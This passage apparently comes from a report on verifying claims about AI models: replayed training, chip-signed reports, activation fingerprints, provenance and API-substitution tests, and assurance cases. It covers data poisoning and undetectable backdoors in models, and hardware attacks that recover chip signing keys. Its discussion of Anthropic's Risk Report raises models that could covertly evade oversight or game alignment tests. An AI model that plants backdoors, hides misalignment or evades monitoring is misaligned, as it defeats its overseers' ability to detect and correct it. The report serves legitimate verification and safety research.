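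Memory tests cannot reveal undeclared data, because the verifier does not know what to test for, but repeating the training segment that contains the data can. Choi and colleagues used this method to detect the addition of 50% more text from the same source, or 5% more from a different one. Their training run had 18 segments. If a trainer hid extra data in half of them, repeating three at random would catch at least one of those with 90% probability, using a sixth of the compute needed for training. If the extra data were in only one segment, the probability would be 17%, unless the verifier could identify that segment from an unusually large change in the weights.

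None of these tests detects small additions to the training data, so a verifier would probably miss the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, because the training data depends on what the model does, so nobody can fix it in advance. The verifier also needs access to the data, weights and code, and to hardware that can repeat a segment.

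### Replicated training and exact replay

A customer can avoid setting a tolerance by hiring two providers to run the same job and comparing their results. Each provider records a hash of the weights after every step. If the final hashes match, the customer accepts the model. If they differ, a referee compares the hashes halfway through, then halfway through the part that contains the first difference, and so on. For a run of a million steps, the referee needs about 20 comparisons to find the first step where the providers disagree. The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation in that step, recomputes it, and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

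The customer pays for the training twice, but the referee has very little to do. If both providers cheat in the same way, no dispute arises. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this method also doesn't let an outsider check the result alone afterwards.

The method fails if two honest runs can produce different weights, and they usually do, because graphics processors round long sums differently from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences accumulate. One remedy is the software mentioned earlier that fixes the order of every operation, which makes it somewhat slower. Another is integer arithmetic, though Xia and colleagues consider it an open question whether integer formats are accurate enough for training.

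Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a third remedy in 2024. The trainer computes in higher precision than it needs and rounds the result of each operation, which removes most small differences. Differences can remain when a value falls very close to a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer gets 0.12345001 and the auditor gets 0.12344999, rounding to four decimal places gives 0.1235 and 0.1234. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. This allows exact replay on different types of graphics processor, but both parties have to use the slower arithmetic and the trainer has to store the log.

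### Reports signed by a chip

With a trusted execution environment, the verifier relies on a chip's signature instead of a proof. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip hashes the program, encrypts the program's memory, and signs a report containing the hash. The verifier checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the expected program. If the program also hashes the weights and includes the result in the report, a customer can tell which model produced an answer.

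An auditor can also run a test in the protected area without revealing the test questions to the company or seeing the company's weights. Each party encrypts its files so that only the program in the protected area can read them. The program runs the test and releases the score and a signed report that identifies the program, the questions and the weights by their hashes. In zkLLMPoT, by contrast, the company sees the questions once it has committed. Both parties need to inspect the program beforehand, because a faulty one could leak the weights or miscalculate the score.

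The chip runs the model at close to its normal speed, and Peng and colleagues rate the overhead as low, compared with moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs. A provider can also use trusted hardware for only a sample of the work. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate values during ordinary training and later repeats randomly chosen blocks of the computation in trusted hardware. If a provider tampered with 1% of the blocks, checking 300 blocks at random would detect the tampering with 95% probability. The system added 11% to 36% to training time. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it also stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples, which would come to roughly 90 to 150 terabytes for a million examples.

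The weak point is physical access. Since 2025, several research groups have defeated the protection on current server chips by placing an inexpensive circuit board between the processor and its memory. The memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled values, so the researchers could recognise patterns and work out secrets. In some cases they recovered the keys that sign the reports. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran in the protected area.

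Chip makers generally state that their protection does not cover attacks of this kind. That may be acceptable to a company that rents a server and mainly fears hackers, but it is a serious gap when a provider makes claims about its own service, because the provider owns the machines and can open them. A verifier who relies on such reports therefore also needs assurance about who has physical access to the hardware, for example by having a third party run the data centre.

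### Fingerprints from a cooperating provider

A provider can also send a short summary of the model's internal activations with each answer. A verifier with the same weights runs the model over the prompt and the finished answer and checks that the activations match the summary closely enough. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. The comparison must allow for rounding, so Xia and colleagues class these summaries as taking little compute but giving only statistical evidence.

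TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its developers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Sun and colleagues introduced SVIP in 2024. It uses a small network, trained in advance, to check whether the activations that the provider returns fit the prompt and the promised model, so the customer does not need to run the large model. The check takes less than 0.01 seconds per prompt, but it misses up to 5% of substitutions and raises false alarms on up to 3% of answers from the promised model.

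With error rates like these, a single alarm is weak evidence, so the customer has to check many answers. At the upper limits of these rates, an honest provider would cause about 3 alarms in 100 answers, and one that always used a different model would cause 95. A provider that switched models for one request in ten would cause about 12, which a customer could notice. Switching for one request in a hundred would cause only about 3.9, and the customer would need several thousand answers to detect the difference reliably.

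A fingerprint of activations shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could generate the answer with a smaller model, then run the promised model over it once to get a valid fingerprint. The verifier can make this harder by also checking that the promised model would have been likely to choose those tokens.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the prover supplies | What the verifier does | Cost | Who or what must be trusted |
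|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights and a proof | Checks the proof, usually in seconds | About 0.02 to 0.9 s per token to prove an answer; minutes per fine-tuning step | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Proof-of-learning and proof of training data | Checkpoints, data, code and settings | Repeats some segments and tests the model's memory of the data | 1.3% of training for the memory tests, plus the repeated segments | The verifier, to keep the data and weights secret; the assumption that no better forgery exists |
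| Replicated training | Two complete runs with a hash for every step | Compares hashes and recomputes one disputed operation | At least twice the training cost, and slower arithmetic for exact replay | At least one of the providers, and the referee |
| Trusted execution environment | A report signed by the chip | Checks the signature and the hashes | Low for running a model; 11% to 36% for fine-tuning with sampled checks | The chip maker, the program, and whoever has physical access to the machine |
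| Fingerprint of activations | A short summary with each answer | Runs the model over the answer, or uses a small checking network | A few bytes per token and one fast pass, or under 0.01 s per prompt | The measured error rates, and the assumption that the provider has not found a way to fake the summary |

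## Testing a model from the outside for its data, parent and identity

A provider with something to hide will not supply a proof, a checkpoint or a fingerprint, so outsiders have to work from the model's answers. An author might suspect that a company trained a model on a novel without permission, or a customer might suspect that an API (an interface for sending requests to a remote model) serves a cheaper model than the one advertised.

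A tester can frame the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation, for example that the developer left a particular novel out of the training data. The tester computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a chosen limit. That limit is the test's false-positive rate, the chance that it flags an innocent developer. To compute the p-value, the tester must know how the results would vary under the null hypothesis.

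### Why a familiar text proves little

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined membership inference as deciding, from queries to a model, whether a given record was in its training data. A common method is to measure the model's loss on a text, which is low when the model assigns high probability to each successive token. If the loss is unusually low, the tester rejects the null hypothesis that the developer left the text out of the training data.

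Researchers who control the training can find out what counts as unusual by training many copies of the model without the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can do this for a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know what else is in the training data and could not afford the retraining. The false-positive rate is therefore unknown.

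For comparison, testers often use texts that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But new articles differ from old ones in ways unrelated to training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, using programs that never query the model. In a benchmark called WikiMIA, the training texts are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the others are about events from 2023 onwards. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published attack identified 43.2% of the training texts. A program that checked only for dates identified 52.3%, and one that checked which words occurred identified 94.7%.

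Such blind programs beat the published attacks on all eight benchmarks tested. For one benchmark, the designers had tried to remove the difference by comparing scientific papers from two consecutive months. The blind program's lead there was negligible, with a true-positive rate of 2.7% against 2.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, but the attack was barely better than chance. The attacks may still extract some information from the models, but these benchmarks cannot show it.

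Even with perfectly matched texts, the measured false-positive rate can be wrong for a particular article. Suppose that, depending on how training goes, a model has an even chance of predicting one article very well without having seen it, but never predicts other unseen articles well. A tester who measures the false-positive rate on the other articles gets zero, although the rate for this article is 50%.

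Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks also frequently and wrongly flag records that closely resemble training examples but were not in the training data. In court, a company could discredit evidence from such an attack by showing how often it makes this mistake.

An author might instead test whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published text than to unpublished alternatives. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on encyclopedia articles and reviews, but not on the books, would still assign the published version a higher probability, because publishing a text changes what other people write.

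### Random choices that make the test valid

A publisher can avoid these problems by planting a canary, which is a random, meaningless string. A news site might hide one in a page's code, where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. To test a model later, the site generates 1,000 more random strings by the same method and computes the model's loss on all 1,001.

The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train on the canary. If so, nothing distinguishes it from the alternatives, and it is equally likely to have any rank:

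```
P(canary ranks first)        = 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001
P(canary ranks k or better)  = k/1,001
```

A canary with the lowest loss therefore gives a p-value of about 0.001, and one with the tenth-lowest loss gives about 0.01. If the site planted two independent canaries and both rank first, the p-value is about one in a million. These calculations don't require knowing the rest of the training data.

A canary must be in place before the developer collects the page, so the method cannot help with works already published. A poor rank doesn't prove that the developer didn't use the page, because a cleaning program may have removed the hidden text, or the model may not have memorised it. If 1,000 publishers each test a model that has seen none of their canaries, about one canary can be expected to rank first by luck.

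Dataset inference compares the model's loss on a whole set of texts with its loss on a held-out set from the same source. The null hypothesis is that the model does equally well on both. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that the held-out set must stay private, because a developer who trains on both sets removes the difference.

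The owner should also choose the held-out set at random. Suppose a company writes 20 exam questions, publishes ten chosen at random and keeps the other ten private. If every published question later has a lower loss than every private one, the p-value is 1 in 184,756, because there are 184,756 ways to choose ten questions from 20. The test is still invalid if people discuss the published questions online and the developer trains on those discussions.

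Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two further kinds of evidence. A publisher can watermark its texts by slightly favouring words from a secret random list. A model trained on enough of this text learns to favour the same words, and a test can detect this even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. For works already published, the author can look for a short prompt that makes the model reproduce a long passage word for word. The passage should be unpredictable and at least two or three sentences long, so that the model is very unlikely to produce it by chance.

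### Finding a model's parent

A company might fine-tune someone else's model and claim to have trained its own from scratch. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, February 2025) describes a test for this. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated control models, and records the first token of each reply. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The tester concludes that the suspect was derived from the possible parent only if this hypothesis is rejected for every control, and a correction for multiple tests keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

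Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 50%. The difference, in standard errors, is

```
z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 4.5
```

which gives a p-value of about 4 in a million.

With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models on two benchmarks with over 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters. Of the models it flagged, 90% to 95% were truly derived. Choosing prompts on which the known models tend to disagree reduced the number needed to 500.

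The 5% rate applies only to the claim about agreement. Two models that learned from similar text may agree unusually often even if neither comes from the other, and using more prompts makes the test more likely to flag them. If the suspect agreed with the possible parent on 52% of prompts and with the closest control on 50%, the p-value would be 0.19 with 1,000 prompts but 0.002 with 10,000. On the larger benchmark, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 95% to 92%.

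The result also depends on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the flags on the larger benchmark were correct. That benchmark includes medical and coding models, and two coding models may resemble each other simply because they do the same job. Of its 531 models, 383 were derived from others. Where derived models are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false.

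Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of similar data by using the order of the training examples. Developers normally shuffle their data, and a model predicts late examples slightly better than early ones because its memorization of examples fades, as in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Under the null hypothesis that the suspect model is independent of the owner's training run, its probabilities for the examples cannot depend systematically on the owner's random order, even if the suspect's developer trained on exactly the same texts.

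The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Under the null hypothesis, the correlation over n examples has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 examples is one standard deviation from zero, with a p-value of 0.16. Over a million examples, it is ten standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of about 10^−23.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from the open models Pythia and OLMo, and got p-values of at most 10^−8 for all but six. They queried 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also exposed an apparent error in the documentation of one Pythia model. According to the documentation, the developers removed duplicates from the training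 data, but the model's behaviour matches the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^−60.

The test is harder if the owner has only text that the suspect model wrote. One method counts phrases that the text shares with training examples, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive method retrains the last part of the owner's model on reshuffled data, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the middle half of the p-values ranged from one in a million to 0.06.

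An outsider also needs evidence that the claimed training order is genuine. A dishonest owner could sort the examples by the probabilities the suspect model assigns them and present the result as the training order. A court should therefore ask for an order that the owner published or committed to before the suspect model appeared.

Distillation makes it less clear what counts as a model's parent. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of one or more "teacher" models, and the student may have a different architecture and share none of its teachers' weights. Both research groups tested fine-tuned or similarly adapted models, so their accuracy figures do not apply to distilled students.

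A student could agree with its teacher often enough for the first test to flag it. The second test might flag it too, because a model's text can carry a trace of its training order. But a developer who unknowingly collected the teacher's answers from the web could, in principle, end up with the same trace. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore does not establish whether someone copied weights, distilled a model on purpose or picked up its text by accident. Comparing the weights could help settle this, but the suspect's developer would have to provide them.

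### Checking which model an API serves

A customer who can run a trusted copy of the advertised model can compare its answers with the API's in a two-sample test, where the null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. Comparing benchmark scores is less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) shows that a compressed model can score almost as well as the original, and a provider can narrow the gap further by using the compressed model for only some requests.

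One two-sample test checks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), this method has flagged public APIs whose answers deviated from those of the published weights. The paper's own test needs only one API answer per prompt. The customer might generate 100 answers with the trusted copy, score all 101 and note the rank of the API's answer. Under the null hypothesis every rank is equally likely, as with a canary, so over many prompts the ranks should be evenly spread.

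An honest provider can fail both tests by using a different temperature or adding its own instructions to each prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore uses a broader null hypothesis, that the API serves the advertised model under any one of a range of ordinary settings. The test has three steps:

1. Run the advertised model over each answer and measure how surprising the answer is, in standard deviations from what the model would expect of its own text.
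2. Choose the temperature at which these scores average closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of settings that shift all answers together.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3, and compare the count with a limit that honest answers exceed at most 5% of the time under each of 16 to 19 settings.

An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. Across 26 API services that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, the false-positive rate was at most 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two earlier tests, recalibrated for the same range of honest settings, detected no substitutions in the compared cases.

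The new test can still miss a substitute that is closely related to the advertised model. In one setting, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The test never detected the substitution when 10% of answers came from the older version, and detected it only 7% of the time when 25% did.

Customers cannot run a trusted copy of a closed model, so auditors compare a reseller with the official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to such models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of them, using a tool that identifies models by their answers to specially designed prompts. Eleven failed, and another three deviated substantially from the official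 model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

The drop in accuracy shows that the resellers' answers differed from the official ones, but a faulty connection or altered settings could cause it as well as a substituted model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match with another model as support for substitution, not as proof. Passing an audit also does not show what a service will do the following week. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that providers sign a receipt for each answer, but acknowledges that this would not prove which weights produced the answer.

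### Backdoors that no inspection finds

These tests work only if the developer's conduct leaves a detectable trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can sometimes avoid leaving one. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and then charge applicants to learn which tiny changes to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, guarantee approval.

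One of their constructions works with any classifier. The company adds a hidden check for whether part of the input is a valid digital signature. Without the company's secret key, it is infeasible to find any input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, so the bank could not feasibly detect the change by testing.

The bank might notice the check by reading the program, so Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors designed to stay hidden from a bank that has the weights and the training data. These work for certain simple models that start from random numbers. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For any efficient test of the null hypothesis that the company drew these numbers honestly, the chance of detecting the backdoor is almost exactly the false-positive rate.

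This also limits proofs of robustness. A sound verifier can never prove that a backdoored model is robust at an input where a permitted change activates the backdoor. If an efficient verifier could regularly prove robustness for models trained honestly with the same procedure, its success would distinguish them from backdoored models. It must therefore almost always fail on the honestly trained models too. A successful proof still rules out a backdoor that a change within the stated distance could activate.

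The 2022 constructions for buyers with full access cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor is a secret list of numbers that the trainer can add to any input to get a quite different input with almost the same output.

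The weights of honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same distribution, so no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The trainer could also reveal the secret as evidence of origin, and anyone could confirm it with two queries. These results do not cover today's language models. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to some language models, but with cryptographic tools that are far too inefficient for practical use.

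The lattice results that Anthropic published in November 2026 do not appear to undermine these constructions. The signature-based backdoor needs only some secure signature method, so a break in one method would not rule it out. Of the two 2022 constructions for buyers with full access, one relies on sparse PCA, a problem that does not involve lattices, and the other relies on lattice problems. The 2026 construction also relies on lattice problems, but only for the claim that nobody else can find the secret, not for hiding the backdoor.

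Anthropic's quantum attack exploits an algebraic structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that cryptographers add such structure to make lattice systems more efficient, and that generic lattices lack it. The backdoor constructions rely on generic lattices. CIRG states that Anthropic found no better attack on generic lattices and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for their security. If anything, the findings make undetectable backdoors more plausible.

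A buyer can try to prevent or disable a backdoor without detecting it. Taking a vote among models trained on separate datasets protects only against poisoned data, and a trainer who controls the random numbers can plant a backdoor without poisoning the data. The signature-based backdoor can also survive further training on clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers and require a proof that the trainer used them. This works only if the buyer also specifies the training procedure. The buyer can also add random noise to every input, but this is reliable only if the buyer knows how large a change the backdoor needs.

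## Combining the evidence into one argument

A hospital deciding whether to use a machine-learning tool needs a broader claim than any single proof, test or signature can support. An assurance case shows how narrow claims together support a broad one. The broad claim is at the top, with sub-claims beneath it and evidence beneath each sub-claim. The author also states the assumptions needed to infer the broad claim from the evidence. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, for instance in Goal Structuring Notation, one of the standards that Koch reviews.

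### A tool that flags urgent X-rays

For example, a hospital might run a tool on its own server that reads chest X-rays and flags the urgent ones so that a radiologist sees them first. The tool classifies noisy copies of each image and takes a majority vote. If the vote is too close to call, it flags the image to be safe. The top claim is that the tool misses at most 2% of urgent X-rays, and that slight noise or tampering cannot remove a flag it has certified.

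| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses at most 2% of urgent X-rays | 12 misses among 1,000 urgent X-rays drawn at random from last year's records, at 95% confidence | Future X-rays resemble last year's, and radiologists labelled the urgent ones correctly |
| No change shorter than the certified radius removes the flag from this X-ray | A majority-vote certificate with an error probability of 0.1% | The program draws and adds the noise correctly |
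| The maker built these weights from the data it listed | Signed manifests and a signed training record for the weights file 7d20 | The signing keys are safe, and the signers told the truth |
| The server runs the tested weights | A report signed by the server's chip, naming 7d20 | The chip's protection works, and nobody has opened the machine |

The 12 misses give an upper limit of 1.94%, which is rounded up in the claim. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the chip's report, but it would have to cover up to 100,000 runs of the network for each certified X-ray.

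As with the chatbot filter, the case also needs a limit on false alarms, because a tool that flagged every X-ray would satisfy all four rows.

### Adding up the errors

Two of the four sub-claims have an error probability. The chance that at least one of them is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the two, so

```
P(both hold) ≥ 1 − (0.001 + 0.05) = 0.949
```

This holds however the errors are related. If they were independent, the result would be 0.999 × 0.95, which is also about 94.9%.

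The sum grows quickly as the case gets larger. If the hospital wanted separate limits for ten urgent conditions, each at 95% confidence, it could guarantee only 50% confidence that all ten hold. Raising that to 95% would require 99.5% confidence for each condition, which takes about 77% more tests when no test fails.

The certificates have the same problem. Each X-ray's certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, and over 1,000 X-rays these chances can add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee that all the certificates are true. The maker can fix this by setting the error probability at one in a million per image, which brings the total for 1,000 images back to 0.1%. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes, the largest radius the tool can certify then falls only from 1.91 to 1.82.

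The signatures and the chip's report contribute assumptions instead of percentages. The chance of forging a sound signature by luck is negligible, but the key may have leaked or the software may have a fault, and test counts can't give the probability of either. The 94.9% therefore depends on the assumptions in the last column of the table. A hospital that put the chance of a stolen key at 2% could subtract it and write 92.9%, but that figure would combine a guess with two calculated error rates. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole assurance case. When Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such proposals in 2017, they found little evidence that the methods worked and showed that the methods could give implausible results.

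### A gap and a false join

In spring the hospital buys a new scanner whose images are slightly brighter. Every row of evidence is still true, but last year's records contain no images from this scanner, so the tool may now miss far more than 2% of urgent cases.

The robustness certificate does not help, because small changes to every pixel add up. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, raising every pixel by one grey step makes a change of length 4.0, more than twice the largest radius the tool can certify.

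To close the gap, the hospital has to add a sub-claim about the scanners in use and test the tool on the new scanner. If the tool catches all of 149 randomly chosen urgent X-rays from that scanner, the 2% limit holds there too at 95% confidence. This third bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so all three bounds hold together with probability at least 89.9%.

Suppose instead that the maker compresses the weights so that the server can answer faster. The certificate and test results apply to file 7d20, but the server runs the compressed file, say 1be9. All the signatures are valid and the chip's report is accurate, so someone who checks the documents one at a time will find nothing wrong. Comparing the hashes reveals the mismatch, and the maker then has to repeat the tests and certification for the compressed file.

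The same thing can happen without any change to the weights. If the maker ran the 1,000 tests on the single network to save time but certified the majority vote, the two results apply to different classifiers, even though the hash of the weights is the same. The hash has to cover the whole program, including the voting rule and how the image is prepared.

Koch proposes rules that would catch such mistakes automatically. Each piece of evidence must list the exact version it covers and the changes that would make it out of date, such as new hardware or a new requirement. It may support only the kinds of claim its source can establish, so a list of components cannot count as proof that a system meets its requirements. A failed test blocks a claim even if another test passed. Koch does not claim that the scheme has made real products safer. The scheme would have caught the new scanner only if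 someone had included scanners in the list of changes.

### What regulators accept at the end of 2026

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act closely fits this example. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples. The article does not specify an appropriate miss rate or radius.

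That duty does not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act and delayed its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The X-ray tool is a medical device, so the later date would normally apply to it.

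Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The rest, including any on how the maker could demonstrate robustness, were still in development. The European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. A code of practice exists for these models, but following it does not bring the same presumption.

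The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Manis (2026) explains in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale* that, for now, the manufacturer must satisfy both the AI Act and the medical device regulation, which starts from the purpose the manufacturer declares. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a proposal to move medical devices to another section of the Act's list of product laws. For products in that section, most of the Act's duties apply only if lawmakers write them into the product law. In September 2026, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, whose members assess such devices, was still warning against the move (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

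The international standards closest to the methods described here are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, including which properties to state and over what range of inputs. Both parts describe how to do an assessment, but whoever commissions it must set the pass mark. A maker could cite them in an assurance case, but they do not carry the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard under the AI Act would.

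Aviation guidance gives more detail on how the pieces of evidence should connect. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that their data represents those conditions, which would include accounting for a new scanner. It also asks them to verify both the trained model and the version converted for the aircraft's hardware. An applicant who compressed the weights after verification would therefore need to verify the compressed version too. The guidance is not binding. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates systems that stop learning before deployment from those that continue to learn in use, since continued learning can make earlier evidence out of date.

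### An assurance case for a frontier model

Claims about the most capable language models are much harder to support in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a full assurance case. One part argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low for the company's models as of 15 July. It divides the argument into eight claims, several with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations.

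The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's oversight. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Anthropic has not seen severe hidden misalignment, but this is evidence of its absence only if the models could not have hidden it. Safeguards that share this premise can all fail at once if it is false, as separately written programs did in the voting experiment described earlier, so multiplying their failure rates would overstate the protection.

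Anthropic expresses most of these judgements in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". This is honest, because nobody has a procedure with a known error rate for making them, but it also means that nobody can calculate an equivalent of the 94.9%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker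 than the public evidence suggested.

Agreement for a different reason matters here because a conclusion that depends on limited capability no longer holds once capability grows. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the report's limitations. In METR's companion review of another part of the report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

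Jurkovic and colleagues describe their misalignment review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. Shortly before the review came out, Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators that include more access to information.

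METR's evaluators saw extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public version omits most of the evidence they found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors. An outside reader therefore has to include METR's judgement in the trusted base.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such claims. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to. By comparison, everyone agrees what it would mean for the X-ray tool to miss a collapsed lung.

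### Better judgement or confirmation bias?

Supporters of assurance cases argue that writing out the whole argument exposes weak steps that a set of test reports would hide. The exchange between METR and Anthropic is some evidence for this. Because Anthropic had separated its claims about capability, training and monitoring, the reviewers could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. In its spring review of an earlier report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

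The format has also produced unwelcome results. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as noted in the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe rather than safe. She reasoned that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't.

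The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire and had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork.

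*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* contains a milder case of an inadequately checked assumption. The company changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons to a worse one after disclosing a gap in one of its classifiers. According to the report, the gap had lasted eleven months.

Both sides have little evidence beyond case histories. The Nimrod inquiry criticised a badly made safety case, but a careless hazard analysis might have missed the same flaws. METR's reviews show that outsiders can find weaknesses in a written argument, but not that the argument led anyone to a better decision. Leveson does seem right about who should do the checking. The company that writes the case usually wants to release the product, and the August report's extra review came from Claude, the company's model. Koch notes that starting afresh may make a reviewer less prone to confirmation bias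 but does not make them independent of the organisation.

Some engineers include in the case itself a list of reasons each claim might be false, called "defeaters", and accept the claim only once someone has dealt with all of them. For the X-ray tool, the hospital could pay a radiologist and an engineer from outside the maker's company to list ways the tool could fail to flag an urgent X-ray. The radiologist would probably think quickly of a new scanner, and the engineer would ask which file the server loads.
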